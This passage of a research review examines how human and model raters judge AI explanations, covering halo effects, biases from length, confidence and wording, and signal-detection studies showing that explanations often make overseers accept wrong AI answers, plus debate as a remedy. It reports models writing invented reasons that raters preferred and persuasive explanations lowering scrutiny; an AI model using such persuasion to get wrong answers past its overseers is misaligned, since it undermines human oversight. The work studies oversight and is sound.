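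Ratings of AI explanations may be especially prone to this effect. A rater of pupils' work can often sensibly guess one quality from another, because people who write clearly tend to think clearly. The guess is less useful when nearly every explanation is clear. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics pilot, for example, the coherence scores hardly varied, even though models sometimes reach right answers through false steps. A rater who judges logic by clarity or by a correct answer will miss those steps, and an auditor will not be able to tell from the logic score that they were missed.

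### Separate calls for model raters

A model rater can score each criterion in a separate call, without seeing its scores on the others, which is much like using a separate rater for each criterion. Sunkavalli tested this in an audit published in August 2026, using the Portuguese essays, which have five official criteria. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a model's scores on different criteria, after a Rasch model had accounted for the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. Across six cheaper models, the median correlation was .31 when they scored all the criteria in one call and .16 when they scored each in a separate call. The correlation fell for five of the six models.

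Sunkavalli describes the test as exploratory because it wasn't in the plan registered before the study. Lower correlations don't prove that the scores became more accurate, because random noise would also lower the correlations. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the separate raters agreed better with each other, which was evidence against noise, but Sunkavalli reports no comparable check for the separate calls. Each call also showed the model the whole essay, so bad spelling could still have lowered an essay's score for argument.

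Using a different human rater for each criterion costs more than using one for all of them. It is cheaper to have one rater score the logic of every explanation in a batch before starting on clarity. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, which concerns university admissions, cites research finding that scoring applications this way reduces halo. The rater may remember some of the explanations, but will find it harder to recall the score each one got.

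It is still unclear whether model raters show more halo than people. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the models appeared to show more, averaging .26 against .15 for trained human raters. But the models had scored Portuguese essays, while the people had scored English ones on different criteria. After an independent reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had the models score two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the people. This time the models showed less halo. Their medians were .19 and .37, while the human raters had .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second.

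Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the halo measure is unstable. The same human scores produced halo values from .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them alone and from .36 to .59 when the analysis included the models. A developer therefore can't compare a halo figure for human raters from one study with a figure for model raters from another.

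## How wording, length and confidence change ratings

An explanation's wording can affect its score even when a rater is judging only one quality. Spelling and text color are easy to change without changing the content. Length and confidence are harder to isolate, because a longer explanation usually gives more reasons and a more confident one makes a stronger claim.

### Why ease can pass for truth

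Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether it affects what people believe. In the study, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder statements true at the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, raises its apparent truth by about half a standard deviation.

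The usual explanation is that people notice how easy a statement feels to process but not why. Familiar statements feel easier and, in everyday life, are probably more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones, so ease is a rough but useful sign of truth. People seem to learn this association, because Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) were able to train them to associate ease with falsehood instead. People learned this less readily when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color contrast. Feedback might therefore teach raters to discount an attractive layout, but it may work less well for stock phrases they have read many times.

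### Long words and irrelevant neuroscience

If easy text seems truer, needlessly difficult text should make a worse impression. Yet Oppenheimer (2006) reports in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, students read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.7 and the rewritten versions averaged −2.1.

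A thesaurus makes clumsy choices, so the students may have been reacting to bad writing. To check this, Oppenheimer chose, from 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, the one with the highest proportion of long words, and used the thesaurus to replace those words with short ones. If clumsy substitutions were the problem, this should have lowered ratings too. Instead, readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.8 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.3 for the original. Readers also rated Descartes as more intelligent after reading a simple translation (6.5) than after a complex one (5.6), even though they knew who he was.

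All three results are in the same direction, but they are statistically weak. Oppenheimer's main test statistics correspond to two-sided p-values of about .09 for the applications, .06 for Descartes and .05 for the sociology abstract.

Irrelevant technical detail can make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues asked people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological phenomena. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones only restated the finding, and both kinds came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. People without advanced training preferred the versions with neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* adds that the neuroscience helped bad explanations most, while experts thought it made good ones worse. In another series of experiments,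 people usually chose a good explanation over a bad one, but not when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, report that attempts to replicate this effect, and a similar effect of brain images, had largely failed. In their own experiments, readers found a neuroscience study persuasive when it supported what they already believed, and criticized the same study when it didn't.

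Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon. Any extra material that looked like a reason could therefore have produced some of the apparent appeal of neuroscience.

The results on long words and on neuroscience would conflict only if ease of reading were the sole influence on ratings. Oppenheimer changed the words and kept the ideas, so the long words made the text harder to read without adding anything. Irrelevant neuroscience may also be hard to read, but it seems to offer a deeper cause. The questions differed too, since Oppenheimer mostly asked about the author and Weisberg and colleagues asked about the explanation. So we can't predict from how hard an AI explanation is to read whether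 its ratings will be biased up or down. Writing "utilize" instead of "use" might slightly lower a model's ratings, while an unnecessary equation might raise them.

### Presentation and length in students' answers

Research on essay scoring provides clearer evidence, because an essay's presentation is easy to change without changing what it says. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined experiments in which teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors scored different versions of the same student papers. The last column of the table shows where each effect would place an otherwise average paper.

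| Change to the paper | Comparisons | Effect (standard deviations) | An average paper falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting | 9 | −0.76 | 22nd percentile |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th percentile |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th percentile |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd percentile |

In seven of the ten comparisons for spelling and grammar, the raters were supposed to score the content. Their mistakes are consistent with the halo effect that Jansen and colleagues found, in which spelling influences ratings of other qualities.

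Most of these raters had no training in scoring. None of the raters in the handwriting experiments were trained, and only one group was trained in each of the spelling and grammar sets. The trained grammar group showed the smallest effect of the five (−0.24), but the trained spelling group was close to average (−0.32). Trained raters took part in six of the seven comparisons of typed and handwritten papers, so training doesn't remove every effect of presentation.

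Ease of reading doesn't seem to explain why typed papers scored lower, since type is easier to read than handwriting. Graham and colleagues cite earlier research in which scorers said they preferred handwritten papers even though these were harder to read. The scorers seemed to give writers of handwritten papers the benefit of the doubt and to expect typed papers to be more polished. Raters apparently compare a text's presentation with what they expect from that kind of text.

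Spelling probably does little to distort comparisons between AI models, but it could distort comparisons between AI explanations and human ones. An auditor would have to correct the spelling in both before asking raters which reasoning was better.

The effect of length is harder to isolate. Scores on ACORNS, a test in which students explain evolutionary changes in writing, correlate strongly with how much the students write. This could be bias toward longer answers, but students who understand more about natural selection also have more to write.

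Condor (2024), in *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features*, analyzed 7,065 answers to 31 mathematics questions. Experts had scored each answer from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4. Each additional word was associated with a 0.01-point increase in score, so an answer with 50 more words would score about half a point higher. Answers with more grammar mistakes tended to score lower, although grammar wasn't supposed to count. The effect of length varied widely between questions. If it followed a normal distribution, longer answers would score lower on about a fifth of them.

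Condor points out that these results don't show what caused the scores. If each additional valid reason takes 40 words and deserves 0.4 points, scores would rise by 0.01 points per word without any bias. The strongest predictor in the study has the same problem. Answers that included a three-word phrase common in the highest-scoring answers to the same question scored about 0.7 points higher. Condor treats such phrases as unrelated to content, but some of them probably stated the right reason.

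### Assertive and cautious AI text

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how tone and complexity affect ratings of AI text. Language models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers had to check these responses for factual errors, as raters of explanations often do, though the responses were not explanations of a model's answer.

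Hosking and colleagues first tested whether crowdworkers could judge facts separately from other qualities. They mixed in responses that the same model had written for a different request. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. An accurate guide to making sloe gin, for example, is just as accurate if the user asked for something else. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as less relevant, but they also marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them, perhaps because they had already decided the responses were bad.

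In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The crowdworkers saw only the responses. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers marked a response as containing a factual error, excluding cases where the model refused to answer.

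| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every style except the cautious one. In the assertive responses, the researchers marked errors about 11 times as often as the crowdworkers did. The assertive responses were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least by the crowdworkers' count, but the cautious ones were the most accurate by the researchers' count.

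The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they seem to rest on no more than about 60 responses per style. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could recognize the tone of each response. The hidden instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. That is probably why they contained fewer errors, but it makes it harder to explain why the crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

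The crowdworkers had little time to check facts. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. If that rate applied here, they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, although the instructions asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters in a hurry may rely on a confident tone instead of checking.

Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked, but complex responses got slightly higher ratings for overall quality. Across all the responses, quality ratings correlated at .68 with separate raters' judgments of assertiveness and at .53 with their judgments of complexity. Better responses may also have sounded more assertive, so these correlations don't show that tone caused the higher ratings. Still, they suggest that a developer who trains a model on such ratings could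 make it more assertive without intending to.

A better test of stated confidence would keep the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had models explain their answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Participants used each explanation to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Each of the 179 participants saw a given question only once, but across participants each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the answers were about equally accurate in all nine.

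The wording had a strong effect, with participants trusting the answer more at each higher level of expressed confidence. Trusting a confident statement more can be reasonable, because confidence can be informative. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 75–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60% on the same measure. They did better when Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence.

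Whether it is a bias for raters to respond to confident wording depends on what they are asked to judge. If they are estimating whether an answer is right, they should trust confident wording to the extent that it has proved accurate. If they are judging whether the steps are valid, it shouldn't affect their scores, because stating an inference confidently doesn't make it valid.

### Longer AI explanations

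Steyvers and colleagues also found that length increased trust. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest style gave no reasons, only the answer and a statement of confidence. Participants trusted answers more with a short explanation than with none, and still more with a long one. But the long explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, where chance is 50%, and the analysis favored the hypothesis of no real difference.

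The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so participants may not have been responding to length itself. This may not matter much for oversight, because the extra reasons raised participants' confidence without making it more accurate. But most participants were not experts, and they estimated whether the answer was right rather than rating the explanation. A physicist rating the steps might have made better use of the extra detail.

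Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer responses higher scores up to a point, after which repetition became a problem. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for length in ratings of explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, they had 216 people rate AI-written explanations of why a system had recommended a film. About 17 people rated each explanation on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." Word count correlated with the ratings at .46. Explanations that were harder to read also got higher ratings, the opposite of what Oppenheimer found for long words.

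The longer explanations also had different content, so the .46 isn't a measure of bias. The study compared five prompts that gave the explaining model different information. One supplied only the chain of links the system had used to find the film. It produced the shortest explanations, at about 28 words, and they got the lowest average rating, 3.1 out of 5. People could reasonably have found a single sentence unsatisfying.

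The highest-rated prompt strengthens the case that ratings were biased. It included no information about the user's history or how the system worked, so the model had to invent any reasons it gave. The resulting explanations received an average rating of 3.6. People seem to have preferred detailed, made-up reasons to a brief, real one. They had little chance of noticing that the reasons were made up, since they saw only three films from the user's history and nothing about how the system worked.

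Individual raters in this study hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most .11 for each of the five prompts. Yet their combined ratings were clearly related to length, so raters can disagree widely and still share a preference.

Ratings can correlate with length even when raters have no bias toward longer text. Kishore gave simulated human raters no preference for length itself, but their scores still correlated with it at .38. Polite requests tend to include supporting phrases, such as a reason or an apology, which add words. People may also rate longer real explanations higher because of what the extra words contain. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports that people judged longer explanations by GPT-4 to be more readable, and suggests that the added detail may be the reason.

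One study found almost no effect of length. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, showed people AI-written arguments for or against the answers to commonsense questions. The arguments changed how plausible people found the answers, but each additional word was associated with a drop of only 0.002 to 0.004 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.1 points for 30 words.

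This is weaker evidence against a length bias than it looks. Palta and colleagues limited the model to two sentences, so their arguments varied much less in length than those of Steyvers and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the analysis measured only the size of the change in a rating or also its direction, because the paper describes it both ways. If it included direction, longer arguments for an answer could have raised ratings while longer arguments against it lowered them, and the two effects would have canceled out.

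### What a test of bias must hold constant

To show that wording biases ratings, researchers need to compare versions of an explanation that deserve the same score. Most of these studies changed something else along with the feature they were testing.

| Study | Feature that varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Color of the text | Nothing relevant |
| Graham and colleagues, spelling | Spelling errors | Nothing relevant to content |
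| Oppenheimer, applications | Length of words | How well the words fitted |
| Weisberg and colleagues | Irrelevant neuroscience | Length |
| Hosking and colleagues | Tone and complexity | Claims, errors and length |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated confidence and length | Number of reasons |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | Information in the prompt | Length, content and accuracy |

An experiment on how wording, length or confidence changes ratings should use versions of an AI explanation that have the same answer, claims and steps, including any false ones. A model asked to rewrite an explanation in a confident tone may drop a qualification or correct a mistake, so someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should compare the versions and reject any pair whose content differs. Each rater should then see only one version, chosen at random, because a rater who sees both may guess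 what the researchers are testing.

Confidence is hard to vary in this way because a statement of confidence is itself a claim. Researchers can deal with this by asking raters about something the statement isn't relevant to, such as whether a particular step follows from the previous one.

Researchers cannot lengthen an explanation without changing something else, because adding reasons changes its content and repeating what it already contains makes it worse written. Repetition is still useful for testing raters. If they give the repetitive version a higher score for the validity of its steps, that is clearly bias, though a lower score for clarity may be justified.

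Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Kishore suggests controlling for length as one remedy when model raters favor long texts. But if good explanations are longer, this adjustment also removes some of the credit they earned for quality. In the simulated data, controlling for length would take away some of the credit that polite messages deserved for their supporting phrases.

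The test should also include both sound and flawed explanations, because using only sound ones would not show whether polished wording raises the scores of flawed explanations more. If it does, as irrelevant neuroscience did for bad explanations, polishing all the explanations would make the flaws harder to detect.

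## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An explanation may raise ratings by giving people good reasons to believe a right answer or by misleading them. To tell which, researchers can show people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and ask which ones they accept.

### Better discrimination or greater willingness to accept

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped. Suppose a cautious rater accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, while a trusting rater accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. The cautious rater is more accurate if half the answers are wrong (69% against 62%), but the trusting rater is more accurate if only a tenth are wrong (87% against 69%). The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they accept an answer.

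Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of being right, and that the rater accepts every answer whose impression is above a threshold. Impressions vary, but right answers make a better one on average. If $H$ is the share of right answers that a rater accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

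The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(.50) = 0$ and $z(.84)$ is about 1. The sensitivity index $d'$ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, and is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold, and is negative for someone who leans towards accepting answers. Both raters in the example have a $d'$ of about 1, but $c$ is 0 for the cautious rater and −1 for the trusting one.

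A low threshold for accepting answers is sometimes appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance on AI as setting this threshold too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as setting it too high. An explanation that only lowers the threshold makes raters accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. An explanation is more useful for oversight if it raises $d'$, the raters' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

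Raters' threshold for accepting answers can change a lot with little effect on their accuracy. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42% of wrong answers without an explanation and 30% when each answer came with a plain justification. They also rejected fewer right answers (13% instead of 23%), so their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Their threshold (the criterion) moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, while their average $d'$, which measures how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, didn't clearly change.

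### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested five conditions, with 25 people in each. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from the advanced entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

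One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The table gives acceptance rates recomputed from the researchers' reported precision and recall.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
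|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | .19 | −.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | .32 | −.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | .46 | −.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | .54 | −.19 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | .58 | −.42 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so their $d'$ was as high as with arguments on both sides. They were also more willing to accept answers in general. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The figures support the claim that traces are persuasive, but not the contrast with arguments on both sides.

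The researchers' results for false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, support the same conclusion. False trust was 47% among people who saw no explanation, 44% among those who saw a one-sided explanation, 42% among those who saw a trace and 41% among those who saw arguments on both sides.

But the sample is too small to show whether the conditions differ. With about 96 judgments of right answers and 96 of wrong ones per condition, the difference between two values of $d'$ has a standard error of about .27. The largest difference in the table, between a full trace and no explanation, is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.1 to .9. Even when all four kinds of explanation are pooled, the improvement over no explanation is only about 1.3 standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments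 and half the problems were the same for everyone. If full traces really improve $d'$ by the amount observed, a study would need roughly 90 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting it. So the experiment can't show whether traces are informative.

Participants in every condition were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A $d'$ of .58 means that, given one right and one wrong answer at random, people would favor the right one about 66% of the time. Those who saw no explanation would do so 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also scored only slightly above chance on this measure.

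After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they rated a trace helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. We calculate from the published figures that the answer was right about 55% of the time when participants rated the trace helpful and 44% when they didn't. For one-sided explanations, the figures were about 51% and 47%. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would have rewarded explanations that got answers accepted, largely regardless of whether the answers were right.

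### Logic questions, where AI explanations helped

An experiment with questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) had a much more encouraging result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions with ChatGPT-5's answer to each. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. They divided the students into four groups of 20.

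| Shown with the AI's choice | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

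The last column doesn't show how many of the AI's wrong answers the students accepted, because a student could reject the AI's choice and pick another wrong option. We therefore can't calculate $d'$ exactly, but it must have been at least 1.2 with AI explanations. Students without explanations would have had to accept only about 20% of the AI's wrong choices to discriminate that well. They found the right answer in only 27.5% of these cases, so they would have had to pick a different wrong option more than half the time. That seems unlikely, so the explanations probably improved discrimination.

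How far the result generalizes is less certain, because the experiment had only four wrong answers, each with one AI explanation. If one of those explanations had contained a slip so obvious that every student found the right answer, that alone would have raised the correction rate by 18 percentage points, almost the whole improvement.

Explanations didn't help when Cohen and colleagues asked people to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle, then saw an AI model's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the model's answer and was 49% after the explanation, though only the explanation raised their confidence.

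In a second puzzle study, with 20 students per condition, students who saw a written AI explanation chose the right answer in 16% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 38% for students who saw a model's probabilities. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The probabilities also came from a different model than the explanations, so the two groups weren't judging the same set of mistakes.

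### Making explanations persuasive

If explanations mostly work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should make people accept more wrong answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. They all saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or an extreme one. The model wrote the extreme explanations in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style", for example describing a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

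The researchers expected that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately, but accuracy didn't differ detectably between the conditions. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but extreme explanations had less effect than neutral ones, perhaps because readers found them ridiculous.

Marusich and colleagues also looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People relied more on right predictions than wrong ones in every condition, but the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This suggests that the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and may have made them worse at it. This analysis was exploratory, as was a comparison of how many people did better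 than the AI. About 31% did so with a neutral explanation or none, and 23% with a persuasive or extreme one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The results for model raters were similar. On average, the 41 persuasion techniques that Cai and colleagues used were no more effective than a plain justification at making the raters accept wrong answers. A developer therefore can't protect raters just by removing openly manipulative language from explanations.

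### Whether the explanation gives people something to check

An LSAT question is self-contained, so if an explanation misstates a premise, a careful reader can find the mistake by checking the question on the screen. In the income task, the explanations mostly repeated facts from the table and asserted that they pointed to a high or low income. Participants could confirm that the woman had a degree, but not that the degree and the other facts put her above $108,000.

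*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with material that people could check. 162 people judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and another saw only an AI explanation. The acceptance rates below are calculated from each group's accuracy and overall acceptance rate.

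| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 25 |

Overall accuracy was similar, at 81% to 86%, but people with an AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the article, mostly because they had a lower threshold for accepting an answer. The explanation group's $d'$, which measures how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, is imprecise because it would be 1.6 if they had accepted 97% of the right answers and 2.1 if they had accepted 99%.

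The instructions probably contributed to the lower threshold. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Participants therefore had reason to treat a supportive explanation as an independent check, though it was usually closer to an argument for the answer. Raters who know that a model is defending its own answer might be more skeptical.

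People can also look for errors within an explanation itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI reasoning about whether the behavior in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Here a hit means flagging a planted error, and a false alarm means flagging an explanation without one.

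| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | $d'$ for detecting the error |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the image, but has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined model reasoning that had no planted errors. Since the researchers asked directly about errors, people reading for some other purpose may notice even fewer.

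The visual puzzles show that people can miss a wrong answer even when everything they need to check it is on the screen. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. Long proofs may pose a similar difficulty. An explanation seems to help people catch errors when it breaks the problem into comparisons that are easier than solving it.

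### What the rater already knows

Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was before showing them the AI's answer. When people said they knew how to solve it, they judged the answer correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, 64% with a trace and 62% with arguments on both sides. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged correctly 47% of the time without an explanation, 59% with a trace and 57% with arguments on both sides. These groups are even smaller than the full conditions, so the figures are only suggestive, but explanations would plausibly help people more when they can't solve the problem themselves.

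Explanations can even harm people's judgments when they have the answer. In Palta and colleagues' experiment with commonsense questions, people gave 3,000 plausibility ratings from 1 to 5 after reading arguments for an answer, against it, or both. The researchers compared these with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. They included the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, so we can calculate the gap between the two answers' ratings.

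| Arguments shown | Gap on questions about social situations | Gap on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| For and against | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. Arguments for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point, but they also lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones. The researchers suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller $d'$, which also depends on how much the ratings vary. Still, people seem unlikely to benefit from arguments about things they already know, such as that a bedroom is a good place to listen to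 the radio in private.

Relevant expertise may make raters less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Crowdworkers followed wrong suggestions more often than tutors did when the AI gave only a label or a label with highlighted text. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups didn't differ significantly, and over-reliance increased among participants overall.

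People who have already formed a view can be too reluctant to accept AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgments about fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, the person adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. This implies a $d'$ of only about .4 and too strict a threshold for accepting advice, since the AI was right more often than not even when the two disagreed. These figures are for advice without explanations.

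Oversight is harder when a model knows more than its raters. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study are more like those raters than people answering commonsense questions are. Explanations may help more in that situation, but raters are also less able to check them.

### Arguments on both sides

Showing the case against an answer as well as the case for it might help raters who can't find the flaws themselves. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read a full trace (their $d'$ was similar), but they were less willing to accept answers overall. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, two-sided explanations are the better choice, although the sample was too small to establish the difference.

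In one two-sided explanation from the study, the case against a correct solution to an integral listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as a wrong sign in one step. For a wrong solution, the same prompt might lead the model to point out an actual mistake. Readers could learn something by noticing whether the objections are hypothetical or specific, even if they can't do the calculus. But if they notice only that there are objections, they would doubt every answer more. That may have happened in Palta and colleagues' study, where arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.65 to 0.75 points and barely changed those of wrong answers.

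In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person has to choose one, so a general willingness to accept AI answers can't affect the result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about obscure scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

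About half of the improvement from 41% to 58% could have come from guessing, since people who ignored the debate and picked one of the two options at random would have reached about 50%. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports stronger evidence from claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, but fell from 61% to 60% after hearing from one side. Guessing can't explain the 70%, because people who guessed would have been right about 50% of the time.

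Earlier debate experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. That fits the results for explanations, since a quotation gives the judge evidence to weigh, and without one the judge may be able to compare only how convincing the arguments sound.

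## Whether readers can tell how the model reached its answer

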